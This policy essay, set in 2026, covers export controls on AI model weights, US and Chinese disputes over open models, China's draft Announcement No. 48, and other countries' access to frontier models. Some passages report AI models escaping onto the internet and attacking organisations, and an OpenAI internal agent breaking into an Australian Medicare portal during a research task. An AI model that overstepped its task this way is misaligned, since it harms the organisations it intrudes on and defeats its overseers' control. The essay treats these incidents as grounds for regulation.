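In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the first US export control on model weights, as part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the control did not apply to weights freely available to the public.

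Export licensing works by blocking unapproved transfers, which is impossible once anyone in the world can download the model weights. US export rules had long excluded published technology for this reason. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also judged that the economic and social benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being.

The same logic affected closed models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule exempted any model trained with less compute than the most advanced published one. If C is the training compute of that published model, the threshold was in effect

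max(10^26, C).

If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, closed models trained with less compute would have been exempt from the American controls. The reasoning was that nobody would steal a model weaker than one they could download. Under this exemption, a foreign laboratory could apparently have loosened the controls on American companies by publishing a large enough model.

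The control on weights never had practical effect. According to BIS, companies had 120 days from publication to comply, until 15 May 2025. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

### The American dispute over Chinese models

Officials in the new administration soon looked for other ways to deal with open models from China. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four attempts in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which requires a licence for exports to listed companies. It also drafted separate rules under its supply-chain powers. Security officials considered a public warning against Chinese models. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host the models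 only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all four.

The idea returned in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such theft. Uren (2026) wrote on 24 July that the government seemed certain to list some Chinese companies.

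Moonshot denied the accusation, and the dates also cast doubt on it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, which left 37 days to collect Fable's answers, train on them and finish the model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that K3 probably wasn't trained on Fable's answers. Moonshot may still have copied earlier models. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named it as one of six Chinese developers that had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

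Opposition came quickly and mostly from business. The Little Tech Association organised a separate letter, which 179 start-ups signed on 22 July. It said that nearly half of the start-ups the association had surveyed built directly on Chinese open-weight models. The larger industry letter followed two days later and did not mention China. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competitors.

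The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a New York Times report that the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries had spent weeks discussing sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After the outcry they backed off, at least for now, and turned to making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, told the Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

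Some security specialists still wanted restrictions. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, proposed testing, standards and restrictions. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed letting any model from any country onto the American market once it had passed safety tests. China could hardly object in principle, since it already screens models before developers may offer them to the Chinese public.

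According to Zhou, the government had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. Doing so might not have achieved much, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company more directly than what they download from it. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face still used its model.

Congress is considering narrower measures. A House bill would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, and the Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten named Chinese developers. On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees compared Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure, and they propose an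 "AI bill of materials" so that buyers know which models a product contains.

The administration has made it harder to build Chinese models. Since 19 November, American companies have needed licences to give Chinese developers large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Z.ai's next flagship model is already late, partly because American laboratories have become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

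### Irreversible release and the risks of closed models

In a post on 27 July, Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic had not signed the industry letter. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a "public good" and agreed that they increase competition and give customers more control. He objected to the dangerous ones, which a developer can't withdraw, monitor or reliably safeguard once they are public.

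In September an American laboratory reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. According to the House committees, anyone can remove the Z.ai model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

The industry letter concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but replies that closed models aren't safe either, because thieves can steal them, customers can misuse them, and outsiders may not notice when they fail. There is evidence for each of these risks. LLaMA's weights leaked within a week of Meta offering them to approved researchers. Six Chinese companies copied abilities from closed American models on a large scale. Anthropic has reported that its own models escaped onto the internet and attacked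 three organisations, and it learned of this only afterwards.

These cases show that keeping the weights private isn't enough, but a company that does so can still respond. Anthropic said in October that new defences had reduced the amount of reasoning text copiers could extract from its models by 90 to 99 per cent, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The developer of an open model can do nothing comparable about copies already in circulation.

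A better argument for the letter's position is that defenders need strong models too and may find closed ones unhelpful, as Hugging Face did. Amodei doubts that this argument holds in every field. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it. But he fears that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

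Yet Amodei also opposes a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the users he worries about. Such a ban would mainly protect companies like his from competition. He would require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and use the results to determine whether open ones are more dangerous. He concedes that this would work only if it were global, so China would have to take part.

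## The Chinese government's case for open release under export control

Amodei's plan to test every capable model before release would need China to take part. The Chinese government wants a say over which models leave the country, but it also wants Chinese companies to keep publishing weights. It sees these aims as compatible because companies share most of their technology with the world while the state keeps a legal power to hold back the parts it considers dangerous. In October 2026, the government proposed rules to put this into practice.

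### Why open release suits Beijing and the companies

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, describes how open models benefit China in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 put China closer to the lead than most foreigners had assumed, and it probably surprised many officials in Beijing too. Later open models, especially Alibaba's Qwen, brought Chinese technology into the daily work of companies everywhere. Their users may come to view China more favorably and buy services from Chinese cloud providers. Cheap open models also threaten American laboratories' high prices, which gives Beijing a way to retaliate against US chip controls.

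Some of these gains are speculative. Airbnb and DoorDash paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they used, and it would be hard to measure whether engineers think better of a country because they run its software. The pressure on American prices is much easier to observe.

A shortage of chips gives Chinese start-ups a more practical reason to publish weights. Chips that are being used to serve customers can't be used to train the next model. If a start-up publishes its weights, other companies can run the model for users on their own computers, and the start-up can keep more of its chips for research. This reason has become stronger since November, when Washington began requiring licences for Chinese developers' use of overseas data centres. Open release also brings attention, as DeepSeek found, and that helps a young company raise money and hire. Alibaba has a large cloud business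 and needs this help less, which may be why it has sometimes kept its best model closed.

### Equal weight for development and security

The official formula for balancing these benefits against the risks predates current AI models. Xi Jinping said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition for development. China's main regulation on generative AI requires the state to put equal emphasis on development and security.

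The formula gives little guidance for decisions because it doesn't define how much danger would justify stopping a release or who has to prove the danger. Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, so an official can apply the formula to dangers as different as a cyberattack, a political protest and an AI system that escapes human control. Webster reads the formula as a sign that the government recognises the tension, insists on having both anyway, and has not yet decided how to balance them.

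### Assessment and filing before a public launch

The government already controls which models companies may offer in China. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which apply to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that includes nearly every public chatbot. Before launch, the provider must assess its service's security and file with the administration, whose officials can test the model themselves.

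A technical standard from February 2024 shows how such an assessment works. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is asked. A third set contains at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent. Without this third set, a company could pass with a model that refused to discuss anything sensitive.

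Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) describes this system as a gate that China could also use for dangerous models. The procedure would allow this, since officials already see a service before the public does. But most of the risks in the standard concern forbidden or harmful text, and a model could answer political questions acceptably while being very good at hacking hospital computer systems.

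The regime also has a gap for open weights. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts organisations that develop models without offering such a service, so a company that only uploads weights to a foreign website is probably outside it. Most large developers also run a chatbot in China and have to file for that, and Webster notes that Chinese models carry some political discipline in the weights themselves. Until October, though, Chinese law had no comparable procedure designed for weights going abroad.

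### Three signals in July 2026

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Meta's Muse Spark Open, released three months later. Kimi K3's release set off the dispute in Washington over sanctions on Chinese developers and made it harder to argue that China published only second-rate models.

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai the next day. In the first of four points, he called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In the second, he asked for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable, and he closed the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks that some listeners overlooked these later remarks when they concluded that China was committed to open weights whatever the risks. The words about open source are also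 a weaker commitment than they seem, because they go back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed, in which they referred to sharing technology in general.

However, Chinese authorities had talked privately with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). On 21 July the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was leading consultations on tighter export controls, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reports that the consultations covered training data and chip designs as well as models.

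The speech and the talks are compatible, since a government that wants to encourage most open releases and stop a few has to decide which ones to stop, and it would naturally ask the companies. The talks resulted in a published proposal three months later.

### Announcement No. 48

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely export. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates the catalogue, one part lists technologies nobody may export and a much longer part lists restricted ones. Exporters of restricted technologies need a licence. A revision in July 2025 added methods for making lithium-ion batteries, in which China leads the world.

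On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Twelve concern solar power and five concern biomedicine. The other 23 concern AI, and the ministries group them under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and require a licence for the other 26.

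The proposed export bans include technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Technology that uses AI to find software flaws would need a licence, Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* for the state news agency Xinhua. The distinction makes sense for specialised tools, because defenders also have to find flaws but few need malware that changes itself to avoid detection. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that can do both. The effect on general-purpose models will depend largely on whether officials read these items as covering only dedicated tools.

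Two other bans depend on a model's training data or on whom it serves. Companies could not export a large model that they had trained on "core data" and offered as a service. Chinese law uses that term for data closely tied to national security, the economy's lifelines or major public interests. A model trained on "important data", the next category down, would need a licence. Neither rule depends on the model's size.

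The draft treats agents similarly. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an item-by-item review of the annex, reports that an agent system counts as advanced if it breaks a task into at least 20 steps, runs at least 60 agents at once and uses at least 200 tools. Exporting such a system would require a licence, or be banned if the system were mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. The draft would also require licences for designing AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and for the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

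### Three tests for a large model

A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

C ≥ 10^26, or N ≥ 2 × 10^12, or R ≤ 10,

where C is its training compute in FLOP, N its number of parameters, and R its world ranking on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The compute test uses the same threshold as the laws of California and New York, 10^26 FLOP, but on its own it would miss many Chinese models. DeepSeek's V3, for example, took only about a thirtieth of that to train. Like many Chinese models, it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the computing needed. A model that used 50 billion parameters per token would need about 333 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, over 20 times as many as V3 had.

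The parameter test covers some models that economise in this way, apparently because it counts all of a model's parameters, including those a given token doesn't use. Kimi K3 would easily exceed the threshold. DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, would fall below it, but R1 did so well on benchmarks at release that it would probably have needed a licence on its ranking alone.

The ranking test is attractive to a regulator because nobody needs to update it. A model drops out of the restricted group once ten better ones exist. This fits the ministry's promise to remove technologies from the catalogue as they fall behind, which it made in an interview reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

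A threshold based on rank is much less convenient for developers, who know a model's size before training starts but can only guess how it will rank against competitors' unreleased models. Rankings also differ between evaluations, and a model could easily come eighth on one and fifteenth on another. The interim rules leave exporters to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Token Runner could not confirm which companies' models the draft would cover, and the ministry has named none.

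### What the draft leaves free

Selling API access to a model would not count as exporting it, because the weights stay in China. The ministry's spokesperson said that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The American government took the opposite view in June, when it treated foreigners' use of Fable as something it could license.

The route by which a restricted model reaches foreign users would therefore matter more than what they do with it.

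| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version running on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| Weights already published | Outside the controls |
| New open release | Simplified procedure, such as an automatic licence |
| The developer's own overseas cloud | Simplified procedure may apply |
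| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The exemption for published technology covers only what is already public, so a company could not avoid the rules by uploading a new model and then claiming the exemption. But according to Xie and Huang, the spokesperson promised a procedure for new open releases that would let a company export almost as soon as it filed. Exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get further help if they served joint projects, such as building a country's own AI skills.

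Parts of the draft are strange if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. A bank in Singapore that paid a Chinese developer to install a restricted model on its servers would have to wait for an ordinary licence, even though the developer would know exactly who the customer was. If the developer published the weights instead, the bank could download them, and so could any criminal gang, yet the draft would restrict this less. The difference makes more sense as industrial policy, since a published model attracts users worldwide while a private installation mostly transfers know-how to one foreign company.

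Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, defends this leniency on safety grounds. Training a top model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer. If the weights are public, universities, small firms and governments can reproduce a safety problem and develop tools to address it, so a country does not have to be a technological leader to judge the risks. The account argues that the American approach is based on a mistaken belief that powerful technology is safe only when a few actors control it.

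This is a good argument for letting many people examine a model, but not for giving it to all of them at the same time as attackers. A staged release that began with researchers would give much of the same benefit. Chinese officials have not explained why they prefer immediate publication to that alternative.

### What is in force and what is still a draft

The bans, licences and exemptions are all proposals, and they take effect only when the ministries adopt a revised catalogue. The public could comment on them from 16 October to 15 November. On 28 October, Token Runner found no amended draft or final version on the ministry's pages.

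Registration is different, because the announcement imposed it from the day of publication until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register in the ministry's online system before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

- transfers ownership of it abroad;
- licenses it for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control, if it owns the technology.

The ministry can add other cases by notice, and exports that were already under way on 16 October also count. The company must state the technology's exporter, recipient, destination, purpose and approximate cost. These requirements suit a transaction with a buyer, but an open release has no particular recipient or destination, and usually no price.

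The announcement's list of cases to register doesn't include open releases. They presumably fall under licensing for use abroad, since a developer who publishes weights attaches a licence that foreigners can accept. The first companies to register evidently read the announcement that way.

### Automatic approval or a brake

DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had both completed registration by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to Yuyuan Tantian. It said they had then completed open releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax confirmed its registration in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day.

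The two registrations were not licences, although *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, calls them an approval. The companies filled in a form, and the announcement does not mention any need for an official to agree. The speed of the registrations is therefore only weak evidence of how fast licensing will be. It does show that the ministry did not use the interim period to hold up open releases by two of the best-known developers, which it could have done by delaying their forms.

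The drafting process also gives some support to those who expect little disruption. Officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that the AI items kept changing to follow developments in the industry, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' suggestions. If July reports that officials had considered limiting foreign access in general were right, the exemption for APIs may be one result of the consultation. The ministry says that the great majority of AI technologies will remain free to export. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who call the revision routine and say it will not impede exchanges of technology.

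State media had an interest in calming investors and foreign customers that week. The lawyers were less reassuring than the headlines and said they now wanted clearer operating guidance. A company needs to know, for example, which evaluations count towards the top ten, and whether "automatic" means within an hour or within a month. Under the regulations behind the catalogue, officials normally have 30 working days to decide on an application and up to 15 more once the exporter has signed a contract. A developer's model may lead other open models for only a few weeks, so the difference between the two procedures matters a great deal.

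A precedent from 2020 supports the sceptics. While the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the two Chinese ministries added recommendation algorithms to the restricted list, so any sale that included TikTok's algorithm needed Beijing's permission. Every buyer knew that the government could refuse a licence, so it could influence the negotiations without doing so.

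The new rules could work in the same way. Even if the ministry granted licences automatically, it could later change the rule for granting them. It would also learn of each major release before the public did, whereas American officials get advance notice of open models only if the developer volunteers it. Both sides of this dispute may therefore be right at different times, since licensing could be close to automatic in an ordinary month and then restrict releases after a serious incident, with no new legislation.

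### What might end open releases

Webster wrote two months before the announcement, but most of the analysis still applies. Webster notes that Beijing could already have stopped any company from publishing weights, by legal or other means. Officials therefore did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Webster also considers what could change their minds.

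Webster finds it unlikely that open models would help opponents of the Communist Party get around censorship, a risk that foreign observers often expect to concern the government. An open model could do so in theory, but a dissident would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms, which verify users' identities and monitor what they write. If discontent were strong enough to overwhelm these controls, the party would be in trouble with or without AI. The best models can also need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity.

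Cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger. A Chinese open model could help criminals or hostile states attack China's own critical systems, or cause a disaster elsewhere for which the world blamed China, much as it did over Covid. But Webster doubts that any particular benchmark score would be decisive. Chinese networks were already vulnerable to American intelligence agencies, which have strong models of their own. And Anthropic's experts used a great deal of computing power to find the well-known flaws with Mythos. The relevant attackers have the skill, computing power and motive to hurt China and so far lack only a better model, and there may not be many of them.

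Webster asked in August how officials would react if an open Chinese model became as capable as Mythos. The September report on Z.ai's newest open model suggested that one already had, at least in building exploits. A month later Beijing proposed to make approval of new open releases nearly automatic. The draft was already well advanced by then, so it may not show what officials thought of Z.ai's model. But they had time to change it and apparently didn't want to, which suggests that the threshold for a ban is higher than many foreign observers had assumed. The argument about scarce expertise will probably weaken as models become able to do more of an attack without skilled help.

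A biological or chemical weapon could have a stronger effect. Webster suggests that even a laboratory demonstration might capture the leaders' imagination. They could respond without banning open weights, by requiring developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or to train models to refuse dangerous requests. Only removing the material would make an open model much safer, because users can easily remove refusals, while restoring knowledge that a model never had takes more work and expertise.

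Officials may also feel that it is safe to wait. In August, the common view in Silicon Valley was that the best open Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones. If a new generation of AI turns out to be unexpectedly dangerous, the Americans will probably find out first, and Beijing can then hold back the next Chinese release. This is a reasonable strategy for a follower, but it relies on American companies noticing and disclosing such dangers. It also gets weaker as China catches up, because Beijing would have less warning.

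Beijing may never have to make the decision, because companies can close their best models for commercial reasons. Webster thinks that is most likely why Alibaba did so earlier in the year. The October draft slightly increases the incentive to close models. A Chinese company that sells foreigners access to its strongest model through an API needs no export licence, whereas one that publishes the weights has to file with the ministry for a licence that is supposed to be automatic but may not be.

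## The case for guaranteed access in countries that rely on foreign models

The US and Chinese governments can each withhold a model that businesses in other countries depend on, without consulting those countries. In most countries, banks, hospitals and ministries increasingly use models built abroad, and attackers can use the same models against them. The governments of these countries therefore want three things from their suppliers: early warning of dangerous models and incidents, a chance to test models before release, and an assurance that service won't stop suddenly.

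The moral argument for guaranteed access is the same as the one for public disclosure, that people who bear a risk have a claim to know about it and take precautions. Foreigners have an additional reason to make this argument, because a Canadian who dislikes a US Commerce Department decision cannot vote in American elections. On the other hand, a government's first duty is to its own citizens, and a company owes its foreign customers little beyond what their contracts promise.

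### What the June shutdown did abroad

The export-control order of 12 June covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic complied by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that Anthropic had announced the expansion of Project Glasswing only ten days earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lost access to both models while it was still evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

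Foreign defenders also had to wait longer than American ones. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American.

Legion, the American legal technology company that sued over the order, is based in San Jose, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond what export-control law allows.

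Legion also described Fable 5 as integral to building and running its platform, which is hard to believe because the model had been on sale for only three days. The order didn't cover Anthropic's older models, so customers could presumably go back to those, and the direct damage abroad was probably modest. A similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would do much more harm. The Commerce Department addressed the June order only to Anthropic, but it can send such a letter to any company. Gizmodo reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

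Businesses can plan for ordinary export controls. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted by SC Magazine UK, says the rules on semiconductors generally set out restrictions in advance, so companies can write their contracts around them. The June order, by contrast, came with almost no notice.

### Britain's access and its legal basis

Britain has had better access to unreleased models than any other customer country, but it has almost no legal right to that access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of a government department, relies on the companies' goodwill. For example, AISI has a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind, but such documents normally create no legal obligations. The companies also benefit, because AISI's tests before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities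 that they could then fix.

In an earlier response to Parliament, the UK government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It had not done so by the summer of 2026. In July a minister told Parliament that legislation might eventually come, but that AISI already received recent frontier models before their release (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*).

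Eleven weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked the American laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The administration reversed its request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing a Telegraph report, calls the reversal a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. But the permission, like the request, is informal, and the White House could withdraw it just as quickly.

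In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had already proposed a regulator with the legal power to compel companies to hand over models for testing and to set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to access models, require incident reports or halt a deployment.

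Such a power would help if a company were merely reluctant to share its model, but much less if the company's own government forbade it, because the company would then have to break one country's law or leave the other's market. The committee recognises that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. It is asking for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

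### The European Union, Canada, India and South Korea

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office a legal power that Britain lacks, to examine models or appoint independent experts to do so. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this published legal basis with the classified threshold in Trump's June order. But it finds that laboratories are reluctant to give the AI Office access because the office is a regulator. AISI may get more access from the companies partly because it can't fine them.

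These powers were not yet enforceable in June, and they apply to models offered in Europe, so they are of limited use if a developer keeps a model out of the European market. The EU had to negotiate for access to Mythos. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of talks, and the export order removed it days later. European leaders met Trump and the heads of the AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian soon afterwards, but RUSI reports that they didn't discuss the order and that the meeting was inconclusive.

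Canada funded computing power before it had any law on frontier models. Its 2024 budget set aside about C$2 billion to provide it to domestic researchers and companies, while a bill to regulate high-impact AI systems lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. This funding might eventually have given Legion's Canadian developers another model to use, but it did not give the Canadian government any say over the model they lost.

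In 2024 India approved a five-year AI programme worth about $1.25 billion, and in 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam to build a large language model from scratch. Indian commentators saw the events of June as another reason for such plans. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that Washington has changed the purpose of AI governance from protecting the public to strengthening the nation, and that other countries can no longer be sure who will get access to frontier models.

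South Korea has combined spending with regulation. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative, so officials have someone to contact when there is a problem with a model. In 2025, the government also chose five teams to compete in building a national model. SK Telecom led one of the teams. According to Dean Ball, American officials later complained about the company's access to Anthropic's technology.

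### The Medicare breach in Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

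OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's address for public tips. Staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email.

A reporting rule could have prevented only part of the delay. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI knew what had happened, and at least 29 passed afterwards. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have removed most of the second delay. Only better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened the first, and the Australian government was at fault for the further nine-day delay after the email.

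Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 10 November his government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety standards, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that takes no reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. The government plans to legislate in 2027.

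The standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia and require it to report "misaligned behavior" as well as break-ins, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). It is still unclear whether the June breach broke any Australian law. OpenAI has apologised for the breach and for its slow response.

Testing models before release would not have prevented this incident, because OpenAI was not about to release the agent. A condition on market access could also miss such cases, because a laboratory that sells nothing in Australia could still run an internal agent that breaks into an Australian server. The criminal offence might legally cover that case, but Australia would have to enforce it against a company with no local staff or assets.

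### Whether wider access spreads the danger

The American government has reasons for making its allies wait. The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before laboratories shared new models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If a model can break into networks, giving more organisations access increases the risk that a spy could steal a login or an employee could misuse one. Foreign testers might also learn of a flaw in American systems before anyone had repaired it. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason for the United States to go first: "Because they're American companies".

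The security argument justifies a short head start better than an open-ended one. AISI testers who use a model on the developer's computers don't hold its weights, and they add little risk compared with the millions of customers who may get the model a few weeks later. Banks in London and New York also use much of the same software, so Americans often need to fix the flaws that British testers find. Chatham House warns that excluding allied institutes would weaken the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in an emergency such as an AI-enabled financial crash.

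The argument is more convincing for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards than Fable. Giving it to hundreds of organisations in many countries means relying on the security of each of them. Some customer governments also doubt that they need it. An Australian security advisory, quoted in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, told agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" and should fix long-neglected security basics first. The Medicare breach fits this advice fairly well, since the agent got in through a public reporting page without a password.

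### What a domestic model costs

A country that trains its own model can keep using it whatever other governments do. The computing for one training run is affordable for a rich country. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second and in practice achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the Californian threshold, would therefore take

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

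or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to roughly $140 million. The same arithmetic gives about $5 million for a model like DeepSeek's V3, which took a thirtieth of the computing.

These figures leave out failed experiments, data, salaries and the cost of serving users. The best models of late 2026 have probably also used much more than 10^26 FLOP. A national laboratory would have to keep paying for new runs, or its model would fall behind within months. India's entire five-year budget would cover about nine runs at the threshold, with no money left for other costs.

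A country that builds its own model still depends on foreign chips, and the US government could in principle restrict its use of them, as it has done to Chinese developers. In Britain, companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK have announced a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and the European Commission has proposed a law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure. RUSI sees clear limits to how independent such projects can be.

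Many national models aren't built from scratch. Singapore's programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and UlizaLlama, a Swahili model, is a retrained version of Meta's Llama. South Korea tried to require independence, and in January 2026 dropped the internet company Naver from its competition after finding that Naver's model used a component from Qwen. A model adapted to a local language can be very useful to a school or a clinic, but a government can't use it to find out what the next American or Chinese model can do to its networks.

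### Relying on open weights

Adopting an open-weight model is much cheaper than training one, because somebody else has paid for the training. The supplier also can't switch it off. A government still has to pay for hardware and skilled staff, and the largest models need a lot of both.

The main weakness of relying on open models is that they lag behind closed ones. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A hospital using an open model would probably be as well equipped as an ordinary criminal, but not as well as an attacker who had stolen access to the newest closed model. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025, so this weakness is becoming less serious.

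Most of the best open models are Chinese, so a country that adopts them to avoid relying on the United States comes to depend on China for the next version. China's proposed export licences would let Chinese officials delay it. The British committee also worries that open models are easy to adopt and hard to control once released, and a government that encourages its businesses to use them accepts that risk at home.

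### Negotiating access rights

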